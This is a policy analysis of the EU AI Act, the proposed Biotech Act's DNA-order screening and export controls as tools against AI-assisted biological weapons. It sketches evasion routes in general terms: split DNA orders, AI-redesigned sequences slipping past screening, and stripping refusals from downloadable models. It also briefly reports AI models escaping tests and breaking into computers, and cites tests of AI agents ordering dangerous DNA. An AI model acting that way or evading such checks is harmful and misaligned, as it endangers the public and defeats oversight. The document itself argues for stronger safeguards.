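Many of the weaknesses described so far come from documents or figures that the European Commission can change. It wrote the guidelines that leave out protein models, it oversees the Code of Practice, and the AI Act lets it amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission could therefore make the duties on biological testing much more precise and classify more general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. It could do little about models that are not general-purpose, because the Act's own definition excludes them, and only Parliament and the Council can change that definition.

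### Delegated and implementing acts

A delegated act is a binding measure with which the Commission amends or adds to a law. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows this only for "non-essential" parts of a law, and only within limits that the law sets. The EU's Court of Justice treats choices that require political judgement as essential. The Commission can therefore update a figure or a criterion if the law allows it, but it cannot decide for itself who must obey the law.

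Article 97 of the AI Act, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets out the procedure for delegated acts. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. Either can block it by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts, but those already in force remain valid.

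A delegated act can therefore take six months to enter into force, on top of the time needed to draft it. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. If so, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months, and a threshold meant to catch models with a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the time it took effect.

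Article 97 also lists every provision of the Act that the Commission can change or supplement in this way. The list includes parts of Articles 51, 52 and 53, but not Article 3 (definitions), Article 5 (bans) or Article 55 (the duties for systemic-risk models). The Commission therefore cannot redefine a general-purpose model, ban AI tools for designing weapons or add a fifth duty to Article 55. According to the Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex, legislators gave the Commission new delegated powers in July 2026 over high-risk products, machinery and the classification of outside assessors, but none over models.

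An implementing act sets out how to apply a law uniformly and cannot amend it. A committee of member-state representatives votes on the Commission's draft, and Parliament has no veto. The August 2026 regulation on evaluations and fining proceedings is an implementing act.

### The threshold and the benchmarks

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds for the systemic-risk class when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. The Act gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change.

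The Commission could lower the compute threshold, since the main complaint against the current figure is that it misses models that reach old levels of capability with less compute. But the Commission could also raise the threshold to keep up with the state of the art. If leading developers train with ever more compute, companies could argue that 10^25 no longer identifies the most advanced models. A higher threshold would remove the presumption for some models that would still be just as useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

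Benchmarks look more promising for biology. The Commission could list biological tests and the scores that indicate high-impact capabilities, so that the provider of a small model would know when to notify the Commission. The leading models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have barely changed recently, so a cheaper model could match them on that test even if it were much worse at mathematics or programming.

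A provider whose model was classified on the basis of one virology test would probably object that this is not enough, because Article 3(64) compares a model with "the most advanced general-purpose AI models" across their capabilities. A court might agree. A benchmark for a fixed level of danger, such as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, would be even harder to defend, because the power in Article 51(3) is meant for keeping up with the state of the art. The Commission would face less legal risk if it used biological benchmarks as evidence rather than to classify models automatically.

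### Designating a model

The Commission can designate individual models without a delegated act. Article 52(4) also lets it adopt delegated acts "specifying and updating" the Annex XIII criteria that guide its decision. It could make biological capability an explicit criterion, or add one for whether anyone can download the model and cheaply remove its refusals. Even with new criteria, the Act would still require a designated model to be general-purpose and to match the most advanced models in capabilities or impact.

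The scientific panel can prompt the Commission to designate a model as systemic-risk. Under Article 90, it can send the Commission a qualified alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. According to Uuk, the panel already has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës.

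Suppose a company releases an open-weight language model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and members of the panel find that it is unusually good at helping with virology. They could send an alert, and the Commission could designate the model after informing the AI Board and assessing the evidence. The company would then have to meet all the duties in Article 55, even though its model used less than half the compute that triggers the presumption.

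Getting evidence that a model poses systemic risks may be difficult. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate such risks only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. It can evaluate other models only to check whether the provider is meeting its existing duties, and only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. The Commission might therefore need to show that a model is dangerous before it can use its main power to find out whether it is. This matters less for open-weight models, since the AI Office or its contractors can download them. They could buy ordinary access to a closed model, but this would not show what the model could do without its filters.

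Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and the request must give new reasons. The provider can challenge the designation in court sooner. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, so competitors and researchers should be able to see which models it has designated.

### More precise duties for providers

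For models already in the class, the main problem is vagueness, which the Commission has more room to address. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice called for regular updates and a way to make emergency ones. The Act supports regular updates, since Article 56(8) directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes.

An updated Code could describe a standard attacker, set a minimum amount of chemistry testing and ask signatories to report near misses. Article 56 already mentions performance indicators, and the Code could include some, such as the share of attempted biological misuse that a model's safeguards block. An emergency procedure would be useful if tests suddenly showed, for example, that several companies' models could replace scarce specialists. However, the Code would still be voluntary after any update. Meta could ignore a new version as it did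 the first, and a company that had signed the first might refuse to accept stricter terms.

The Commission can no longer use Article 56(6) to give the Code more authority. That provision allowed it to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", but the Omnibus removed the power. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity, so approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The loss may be small, because the Act never specified what "general validity" would mean for a company that hadn't signed.

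Article 56(9) still gives the Commission a stronger power. If the AI Office finds a code of practice inadequate, the Commission can adopt an implementing act with common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. These rules would bind every provider, including those that had refused to sign the code. They could require all providers of systemic-risk models to assess the risk of biological weapons, and specify tests, baselines and reporting formats.

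The Commission judged the present Code adequate in August 2025, so it would first have to reverse that judgment. It could point to progress in AI since then, or to evidence that providers' results could not be compared. A provider might reply that the power has lapsed, because Article 56(9) includes a deadline of 2 August 2025. That deadline more naturally applies to finishing a code than to finding one inadequate, and the Act requires the Commission to keep monitoring codes afterwards. A finding of inadequacy would also unsettle the companies that had followed the Code in good faith.

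Common rules could set out how to assess and mitigate a biological risk, but a rule forbidding the release of any model above a certain level of uplift might go beyond implementation. How much risk the public should accept is the kind of political choice that the treaty reserves for legislators.

The Commission can also make a single company's commitments binding. Article 93(3) allows this when a provider of a systemic-risk model offers, during a structured dialogue, to reduce a risk. For example, a company under investigation might promise independent biological testing of every version it gives to trusted users. This could be much quicker than revising the Code, but the company has to make the offer.

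The two delegated powers over documentation are more modest. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set binding methods for measuring what providers document, particularly computing resources and energy use. The Commission could require a company that trains a small model on a larger model's answers to also report the larger model's compute, if the company knows it. Article 53(6) lets the Commission update the annexes that list what the documentation must contain. It could add a heading for any biological evaluations the provider has carried out.

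However, a duty to document tests does not require providers to run them, and a delegated act that tried to require testing would probably exceed the Commission's powers. Providers also hand over this documentation only on request. Providers of open-source models outside the systemic-risk class do not have to prepare it at all, so the new heading would not cover the small downloadable models that cause much of the concern.

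### Could the high-risk list cover biology?

The Elcano Royal Institute suggests filling gaps in the Act through its periodic reviews and through delegated acts that amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. It argues that delegated acts take less time and political effort than ordinary legislation. Amending Annex III is attractive for biology because a high-risk AI system does not need general abilities or much training compute. A narrow protein-design program could count as high-risk if its use were on the list, and its provider would then have to assess reasonably foreseeable misuse.

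But Article 7 sets two conditions for adding a use. The system must pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed, and its intended use must fall within one of the eight existing areas. A tool for designing viral genomes might well meet the first condition but would fail the second, because none of the areas is biology or laboratory work and the Commission cannot add a ninth.

The proposal works better for Elcano's own example, persuasive AI. Annex III already has an area for democratic processes, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. The Commission could probably add a related use there, although a chatbot that manipulates people into spending money would fit less easily.

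Even adding an area for biology to Annex III would leave gaps. Whether a system is listed depends on the provider's stated purpose, and no provider markets a chatbot for making weapons. A rule for "AI systems intended to design proteins" would cover specialist software but miss a general chatbot that can do the same job. Annex III also applies only to systems, so someone who publishes only a model's weights could argue that they have not supplied one.

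### Could the Commission bring ESM3 under Article 55?

The guidelines currently leave out ESM3 because it works with proteins and does not generate human language. The Commission could use its existing powers to bring ESM3 under Article 55, but it would have to treat it as a general-purpose model and then designate it as a systemic-risk model.

The Commission can revise its guidelines whenever it considers this necessary, without a vote in Parliament or the Council. Qureshi and colleagues propose that it could remove the language requirement, add an exception to it, or accept models that do a wide range of tasks within one specialised field. The third option suits ESM3 best, because ESM3 does several kinds of work on proteins. But weather models also do several tasks, such as forecasting rain, wind and storms, and the Commission gives them as an example of what is out of scope. To adopt the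 third option, it would need to explain why a range of tasks counts in biology but not in meteorology.

Qureshi and colleagues think the Commission could also rely directly on a broad reading of Article 3(63) and update the guidelines afterwards. The guidelines allow this because they call for case-by-case assessment. Changing them first would still be wiser, because a company could reasonably complain if the Commission had published one interpretation and then applied another to its model.

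To support designating ESM3, Qureshi and colleagues treat its possible help with several stages of a biological attack as evidence of high-impact capabilities. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines such capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the Commission would do better to argue that ESM3 has an equivalent *impact*. It would need evidence, and nobody has yet shown by experiment that ESM3 helps an attacker.

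Lowering the compute threshold by delegated act would not solve the problem. The Commission would have to divide the threshold by about 9.4 to include the large version of ESM3, and by about 3,700 to include the small open version, based on the longer of its published training runs. Even then, neither version would enter the class unless it was general-purpose.

Even if the Commission designates ESM3 before 2 August 2027, the developers may not have to comply until that date. Article 111 gives them until then if they placed the model on the EU market when they released it in 2024.

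The provider could challenge the designation in the Court of Justice, which has the final word on what the Act means. If the Court decided that a model confined to proteins lacks "significant generality", it would annul the designation, and the Commission would have to withdraw its new interpretation and could not use a delegated act to change Article 3(63). The existing powers might be enough for the large version of ESM3, but the legal basis is fragile and would be weaker still for models that do only one or two tasks.

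### Powers used so far and reviews to come

By December 2026, the Commission had mostly used the tools that need no delegated act. It had published the guidelines, overseen the Code and sent formal requests for information. It had also adopted implementing acts that established the scientific panel and set out how evaluations and fining proceedings work. The 10^25 threshold was unchanged in Osborne Clarke's 30 July 2026 copy of the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below it.

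This restraint is understandable for a small office that only recently gained its enforcement powers. The AI Office is at least following the developments that could justify a change. In November it gave the Act's Advisory Forum an overview of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources, but subject to the usual budget procedure, so it does not guarantee more staff.

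Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act at set intervals, and Article 97 adds a report on its delegated powers. The main deadlines are these:

| Deadline | What the Commission must examine |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to amend the list of high-risk uses or the list of bans |
| 2 August 2028, then every four years | Whether Annex III needs new areas, and whether the rules on transparency and supervision need changes |
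| 2 August 2028 | Whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources |
| About 1 November 2028 | The use of the delegated powers that began in August 2024 |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a separate agency to enforce it |
| 2 August 2031 | How well enforcement has worked |

The 2028 review of Annex III is the natural time to consider adding an area for biology, although legislators would still have to approve it. No deadline specifically covers the definition of a general-purpose model, so that question may have to wait for the general review in 2029. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would by then be about 1/120 of its December 2026 level. The Commission can act sooner, because Article 112(10) requires it to propose amendments whenever necessary, taking into account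 developments in technology and the effects of AI on health and safety.

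## Would controls on biotechnology and exports close the biological gap?

An AI model can help someone plan or design a biological weapon, but making it still takes genetic material, equipment and somewhere to work. Governments can regulate these physical requirements as well as the model. The EU already controls exports of dangerous biological materials and equipment, and it is negotiating a law that would regulate synthetic DNA.

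Controls on synthetic DNA would apply whichever AI model an attacker used, including the small, narrow and downloadable models that the AI Act misses. But the EU's DNA rules are still a proposal, they would put no duties on AI developers, and they would not affect an attack that needs no synthetic DNA. Export controls do very little about misuse inside the EU.

### Why control the materials?

Several companies make DNA to order. A customer uploads a sequence, and the company builds the DNA and ships it. Researchers rely on this service for work on vaccines, medicines and basic biology, but a customer could also order part of a dangerous virus. Screening is meant to prevent this. The company checks whether the sequence resembles one from a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

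A strong control on one necessary step can offset a lot of help with the others. In the earlier example of a five-step attack, a model raised a beginner's overall chance of success from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 580. If screening then cut the chance of getting the DNA to a tenth, the overall chance would fall to about 1 in 5,800, lower than it was without AI. These figures are invented, and the result holds only if the attacker needs to buy DNA and cannot find a careless seller.

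Careless sellers are a problem at present. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen their orders, but this is voluntary and has large gaps, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two*. Screening costs money, so a company that does it properly can lose business to one that doesn't. Wheeler et al. (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, name the cost of screening tools as one barrier to adoption, along with existing commercial practices and the difficulty of getting many countries to screen. They helped to address the cost by introducing shared software, the Common Mechanism, which looks for sequences of concern and recognises harmless genes.

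### What DNA sellers would have to do

The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025) is a proposed regulation dated 16 December 2025. Most of it is meant to make European biotechnology more competitive, through funding, faster clinical trials and quicker permits. Chapter VIII contains the biosecurity rules, which apply to "biotechnology products of concern", including certain DNA and RNA sequences and the machines that can make them. The Commission could add products to the list by delegated act.

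Only people and organisations with a legitimate need could obtain a listed product, and members of the public could not buy one at all. For each sale, the seller would have to:

- check the customer's identity, employer and intended use, and documents showing that the institution is genuine;
- judge whether the need is legitimate, considering things like the customer's publications, past orders and laboratory facilities;
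- refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police;
- keep a record of the sale for three years.

The warning signs in Article 46 are mostly common sense, such as delivery to a home address, cash payment for an expensive item, and a change of recipient between order and shipment. Online marketplaces would also have to refuse and report suspicious orders.

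The same checks would apply when one university sends a listed sequence to another, but not when colleagues at the same institution share it. A seller could also skip most of the checks for a customer it had verified in the previous five years, unless the new order was significantly different. Both exceptions spare honest scientists much paperwork but do little to stop an approved scientist who later decides to cause harm.

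Each member state would name an inspection authority that could visit companies and make test purchases. Member states could fine a company up to 5% of its worldwide annual turnover for a deliberate or negligent breach. That percentage is higher than the 3% maximum for providers of general-purpose AI models, although DNA companies are far smaller.

The rules are vaguer about how to screen orders. A seller can only tell whether an order contains a listed sequence by examining it, so the duty to check customers implies a duty to screen orders. But Chapter VIII doesn't set a minimum standard for the screening software or specify how many dangerous orders it must catch. The Commission may publish guidance on the criteria for sequences of concern, which would help, but it doesn't have to.

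Chapter VIII also does not mention split orders, in which a customer buys harmless-looking pieces from several companies and joins them later, so each company might see nothing wrong. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) describes a US bill that would require sellers to screen all orders, verify all customers and use privacy-preserving methods to detect split orders. Britain has guidance instead of a binding law. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets "baseline expectations" for everyone who supplies, uses or transfers synthetic DNA, and also covers synthesis machines.

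### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA, so no company sees the order. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that newer machines, which use enzymes, can produce up to 120 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) at a time, compared with 50 for older chemical methods. A gene of 1,200 base pairs would still need at least ten such pieces, and the user would have to join them correctly. That obstacle will shrink as the machines improve. NTI, quoted by the Arms Control Association, warns that the machines could disrupt the central market that current screening depends on.

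The Biotech Act would treat DNA and RNA synthesis machines as products of concern, so sellers would have to check who buys them. According to the European Commission's *Biotechnology Products of Concern*, the category covers any instrument designed, marketed or configured to make DNA or RNA from scratch, by chemical or enzymatic means, for a user, laboratory or facility. Each machine would also need built-in screening for sequences of concern. The manufacturer could not store the database of those sequences on the machine in a form that users could extract, because it would show them which sequences are dangerous.

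This is probably the right approach, but it would take years to have much effect. Article 45 applies to machines made available in the EU, so it probably would not require laboratories to replace the ones they already have. A skilled user might also be able to disable the screening, and nobody else would see the sequence.

### Does screening work on AI-designed sequences?

Much screening software looks for stretches of an order that closely match a known dangerous sequence. A protein-design model can weaken this method by proposing a protein that does the same job with a substantially different sequence. In a study led by Microsoft, AI-redesigned proteins got past screening tools, according to the Arms Control Association. The researchers and software makers partly closed the gap before publishing the results.

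The study shows that DNA screening can fail and that the developers of screening tools can improve it, but not how often a sequence that evades screening would still work as a weapon. Making a working weapon is much harder than evading screening. Anthropic's test of whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could get DNA orders past such screening also leaves open how often those sequences would work.

Under the Biotech Act, the duty to check a customer's identity and need applies only to products of concern. If the software does not recognise a redesigned sequence as one of these, the seller will treat the order as routine and may never ask who the customer is. The US bill would require checks on every customer, which would cost more but would not depend on recognising the sequence.

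Reporting matters too, because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose screening catches 95% of dangerous orders, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten orders gets through is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If companies refuse orders and tell nobody, a patient attacker has a reasonable chance of getting past even good screening. If the first refusal leads to a police visit, that chance is much closer to 5%. The 24-hour reporting rule could therefore add as much protection as better software, if national authorities act on the reports.

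Determined attackers could also look for a supplier outside the EU. RAND's cost-benefit study of EU screening accounts for both repeated attempts and foreign suppliers. It compares the harm that screening could prevent, including accidents, with the cost of compliance and of legitimate research that screening delays, changes, prevents or drives abroad. Foreign suppliers reduce the benefit of screening but do not eliminate it, because a buyer who has to search abroad is more likely to make a mistake or give up.

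In June 2026, large technology companies and biotechnology experts called for stronger regulation of synthetic DNA, as reported in Euronews' *Tech giants warn AI safety gaps could hand bioweapons to bad actors* (2026). The companies have an interest in this, because rules for DNA sellers cost AI developers very little. But the request is still sensible, because if even the best model safeguards sometimes fail, a check by the DNA seller provides a second chance to stop an attack.

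### What the Biotech Act says about AI models

No article in the biosecurity chapter binds an AI developer. A company would not breach Chapter VIII by releasing a powerful virus-design model without testing it, informing anyone or restricting who downloads it.

The proposal would also create an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, to monitor what AI models in biology can do and help prepare guidance for their developers. If the group suspected that a model outside the AI Act posed a "biological systemic risk", it would send a qualified alert to the Commission and the member states. Half of the group's members could also trigger an alert. If the AI Act did cover the model, the group would inform the Act's scientific panel, which could then alert the AI Office.

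The response to an alert is much less clear. Article 53 requires the Commission and member states to "take appropriate measures", but it gives them no specific power to demand a developer's test results, evaluate the model or stop its distribution. It also cites the wrong paragraph for the alerts, one about dialogue between scientists and industry. Like designation under the AI Act, an alert could come too late for an open-weight model. The Advisory Group could still be useful, since the Commission currently has no dedicated body watching narrow biological models. The group's advice could also support new regulation, which Article 53 expressly mentions as a possible response.

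In recital 102, the Commission accepted in December 2025 that the AI Act does not cover some AI models in biological applications, and that these models can pose "different types of systemic biological risks". The recital doesn't name any models, so it doesn't settle the dispute about whether ESM3, the protein-design model, is one of them.

Article 33 of the proposal would help developers build such models by supporting projects that improve biological data for training AI, including data for "large-scale and general-purpose models". Better data could speed up medical research considerably, but it would be odd for the EU to help pay for training data while letting developers decide whether to assess the resulting model for misuse.

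### Where the proposal stands

Parliament and the Council must both agree to the Biotech Act, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* summary. Neither appears to have adopted a position on the regulation by early December 2026.

On 16 June, health ministers held only a first debate on the regulation and left further work to the Irish presidency of the Council in the second half of the year, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. They had first agreed the Council's position on a directive that the Commission proposed alongside the regulation, which is why some headlines suggest faster progress. The directive concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and organ transplants. Agence Europe's account of the debate on the regulation covers clinical trials, funding and simpler procedures but does not mention DNA screening.

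In Parliament, the public health and industry committees lead on the regulation, and the environment committee was the first to give an opinion, according to EU Reporter. Members have proposed at least 857 changes to the draft report by Vytenis Povilas Andriukaitis and Wouter Beke, judging by the numbering in the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*. Save Our Seeds' *GM microbes* (2026) criticizes Parliament's November vote to loosen rules on releasing genetically modified micro-organisms, but that vote also appears to concern the directive.

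The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, welcomed the biosecurity chapter's controls on listed technologies and sequences in an opinion circulated by the Council of the European Union. But the chapter is a small part of a large and contested law, so a dispute over patents or clinical trials could also delay DNA screening.

### Export controls

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. A company needs a licence from a national authority to send a listed item outside the EU. The list includes many dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, certain laboratory equipment, and chemicals used to make chemical weapons.

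The 2025 version of the list has no entry for the weights of biological AI models. It does cover technology needed to develop or produce some listed items, and an authority might argue that this includes a model trained specifically to design a listed pathogen. That argument would be much harder to make for a model like ESM3, which has many ordinary uses. Article 4 also lets an authority require a licence for an unlisted item that may be intended for a chemical or biological weapon, but the authority has to learn about the particular export first.

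Adding biological model weights to the list would help prevent companies from sending closed models to doubtful customers abroad. It would help less with open models, because the list's controls on technology and software generally exclude material already in the public domain. A developer could argue that it needs no licence to release its weights to everyone, even though it might need one to sell the model to a single foreign laboratory.

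Export law also barely covers misuse inside the EU. Most dual-use items move freely between member states, and the regulation does not control who may own or use them. If a student in Lyon downloads a model from a server in Munich, that is not an export, and if the server is in California, the download is an import, which the regulation doesn't control either.

### The weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, however the weapons are designed. It also requires each state to prevent these activities on its territory. But it has no inspectors or system for verifying that states comply, and negotiations to create such a system collapsed in 2001.

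The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger in this respect. Its members declare relevant chemicals and facilities, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them. Both conventions bind states, which then have to pass their own criminal laws. Neither convention specifies what AI developers must test or which customers DNA companies may serve.

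### What each set of rules would catch

The table compares the proposed Biotech Act with the AI Act's existing rules on models.

| Situation | Biotech Act, if adopted as proposed | AI Act's rules on models |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner uses a small open-weight model and orders DNA from a listed virus | The seller must check the customer and refuse if there is no legitimate need | No duty to test the model for biological risk |
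| An attacker uses a narrow protein-design model to disguise a dangerous sequence | Screening may miss it | Probably no duties for the model's developer |
| An attacker gets a pathogen from nature and asks a leading chatbot how to grow it | No DNA order to check | The provider must assess and reduce the risk |
| An approved scientist misuses material from their own laboratory | Little protection | The provider's monitoring might detect requests for help |
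| An AI agent under test tries to order listed DNA | The seller must refuse and report the attempt within 24 hours if it looks suspicious | Probably no incident report if the order fails |

The last case shows how the two laws could work together. The AI Office might never hear about the failed order under the AI Act, but under the Biotech Act the DNA company would report it to a national contact point. That report would go to police and inspectors, and the biosecurity chapter does not specifically require them to pass it on to the AI Office. Adding that requirement would be a small change to the proposal.

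DNA screening is probably the most useful single addition to the AI Act against biological misuse. It does not require anyone to decide whether a model is general-purpose, how much compute it used or how far it lags behind the leading models. It would also stop some attackers who never used AI. However, it covers only one stage of an attack and protects least against skilled insiders, who already have access to materials and may gain the most from a model's advice outside their own specialty.

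Rules on AI models can apply earlier than checks by DNA companies, when a user is still choosing an agent or planning an experiment. They can also cover later stages that DNA companies never see, such as production and release. These advantages depend on the provider keeping control of the model. Once an attacker has downloaded it, checks on materials may be the only obstacle that regulators can still strengthen.

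### Do these controls help against chemical weapons?

The Biotech Act would do almost nothing about chemical weapons. A person making a nerve agent needs chemicals and suitable equipment, but no DNA. The main overlap is with toxins, poisons that living things produce, because someone might order the genes for making one. The Commission could add only biotechnology products to the list of products of concern, so it could not use that power to control ordinary chemicals.

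Export law is more useful here because it covers many of the precursors and much of the equipment, but it applies mainly at the EU's borders. The Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections are designed to catch states and industrial plants. For one group of common industrial chemicals, a plant must declare its production only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. A person working in a garage would make far less than that, and would not declare it even if required to.

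An existing EU law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, resembles the Biotech Act's checks on customers. It limits public access to chemicals used to make explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Its list is meant to prevent bombings, so it would stop someone making a chemical weapon only if they needed one of the same substances. Legislators could write a similar list for chemical weapons, but it would be harder to apply than DNA screening because many precursors have large industrial markets and a chemical order contains no sequence that software can check.

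## Should the EU pass further legislation on AI models?

The European Commission can, on its own, make the duties on biological testing more precise, and checks on DNA orders could stop some attackers whichever AI model they used. But neither step would require the developer of a narrow biological model to find out how someone could misuse it, or settle whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer never sells. There is a good case for a short, specific law on those two points. Broader ideas from the second half of 2026, such as international inspection and slower AI development, would do less to prevent biological misuse.

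### What people want to change

Qureshi and colleagues make the most specific proposal. They suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose. They consider this robust but expect it to take a long time.

Extending the systemic-risk rules to specialised biological models would also take more drafting than proponents suggest. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to general-purpose models, and Article 55 binds only the providers of such models, so legislators would have to change both. They would have to revise Annex XIII too, because its criteria include the number of users and the amount of training data, on which the small open version of ESM3 would score low. Adding a criterion for whether a model helps people work with dangerous biological agents would matter more than the proposed change to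 Article 51. The law would need to require developers to notify the Commission before release, because a model can be designated after thousands of people have already downloaded it.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that in a plenary debate in October, the German conservative Axel Voss called for mandatory tests before AI systems enter the market, as part of an international inspection regime. Nobody in that account proposed a test or limit specific to biology. If legislators wanted one, they could write a law requiring strong safeguards for any model that might significantly help people with basic scientific training misuse biology, and let the Commission update the tests by delegated act. Parliament and the Council would then make the political choice, and the technical details could change in months.

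The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 for compulsory outside evaluation before a company develops an advanced model and again before it releases one. The Code of Practice has since asked signatories for independent evaluation before release, with exceptions, so a law would mainly remove the exceptions and bind companies that refused to sign. The AI Office has begun to prepare for more outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent. The office has also sought experts for a workshop on "embedded" evaluations.

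The number of evaluators limits what a law requiring evaluation could achieve. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues needed 153 participants. Repeating it for each of the roughly 25 models that Carey counted above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would take about 3,800 participants. In practice, compulsory evaluation would mean computer-based tests and expert opinion, which are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

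Scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of unreleased models that companies develop for internal use, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). Andrš replies that the Act may already bind these companies. Legislators could settle the question by adding one sentence that applies Article 55 to a model from the start of its main training run if the company already has a systemic-risk model on the EU market. The Act would then cover such a company's model in California even if no one in Europe could use it. It would still not cover a company with no business in Europe.

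Several members of Parliament also want to revive the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew. The directive was meant to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The idea divides even von der Leyen's centrist allies, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Brando Benifei argues that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who may struggle to prove fault and causation. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that national governments had been very reluctant to advance the directive, and that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already address some of the same issues.

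Liability would help a hacked company more than the victims of an outbreak, who might never learn that the attacker had used a model. A developer also can't pay more than it has, so one with assets of €50 billion could cover at most 5% of the loss from an outbreak that did €1 trillion of damage. The threat of being sued would therefore give developers only a weak incentive to prevent the worst cases.

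### Calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to Soares. Von der Leyen raised it in her annual address to Parliament on 16 September and said she would bring the leading companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. The Green member Alexandra Geese objected that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post".

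Von der Leyen offered talks but no draft law. More than 70 British MPs and peers want to go further. They asked Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but the government said this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

The EU could cap training compute to force a slowdown. But Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer limited to today's compute could, in a year, train a model as capable as one that would need six times as much compute today. Most leading developers also train their models outside Europe, so the EU could delay sales to Europeans more easily than it could delay training.

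A slowdown would have some value for biosecurity because it would give time to adopt rules on DNA screening and run more laboratory trials. But a slowdown at the frontier would not affect weights that people have already downloaded, or protein models that need very little compute. The incidents that strengthened the September calls involved models escaping tests and breaking into computers, and a slowdown is easier to justify as a response to those than to biological misuse.

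### Are the existing rules enough?

When journalists asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. At a summit in Dublin in October, Henna Virkkunen repeated that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

This is largely true for systemic-risk models already on the market, since the Commission can test them, demand stronger safeguards and order their withdrawal. But both statements were about the most advanced models and agents. The Commission accepts in its own proposal for a Biotech Act that the AI Act does not cover some biological models and that these can pose systemic risks. Quoting "everything in place" against a law on protein models stretches the phrase well beyond the question the spokesperson was answering.

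Benifei, the former lead negotiator, wants a stronger AI Office rather than new powers over released models. But he also supports new liability rules, and told Soares that Europe needs clearer rules "to disincentivize corporate irresponsibility". It is consistent to believe both that the Commission should use its existing powers now and that the law still has gaps.

Some of the people most worried about AI also put enforcement first. The open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, has the support of two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Besides its demands on enforcement, the letter asks EU leaders to support an international board, but it does not ask for a new EU law on models. Putting enforcement first is sensible for an AI safety unit of about 40 people, who would probably have to advise on any new proposal while enforcing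 the current rules.

However, the AI Office can enforce only duties that exist in law. If a company released a powerful virus-design model that was not general-purpose, a fully staffed AI Office would have no more power over it than the present one.

### The weakness of voluntary promises

Supporters of legislation point out that a company can leave a voluntary code as freely as it joined. It would have the most reason to leave when a commitment hurt its business, for instance because an outside evaluator wanted to delay a release that a competitor was about to match.

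The best reply is that a company that left the Code would still be bound by Article 55, and that the Commission could impose common rules through an implementing act if the Code stopped working.

But the specific commitments on CBRN risk and independent evaluators are in the Code, not the Act. A company that left the Code could dispute each of them, and the Commission would have to win case by case. This is a good reason to prepare common rules in advance, but a weaker reason to pass a new law, except to settle how much risk is acceptable, which implementing rules probably cannot do.

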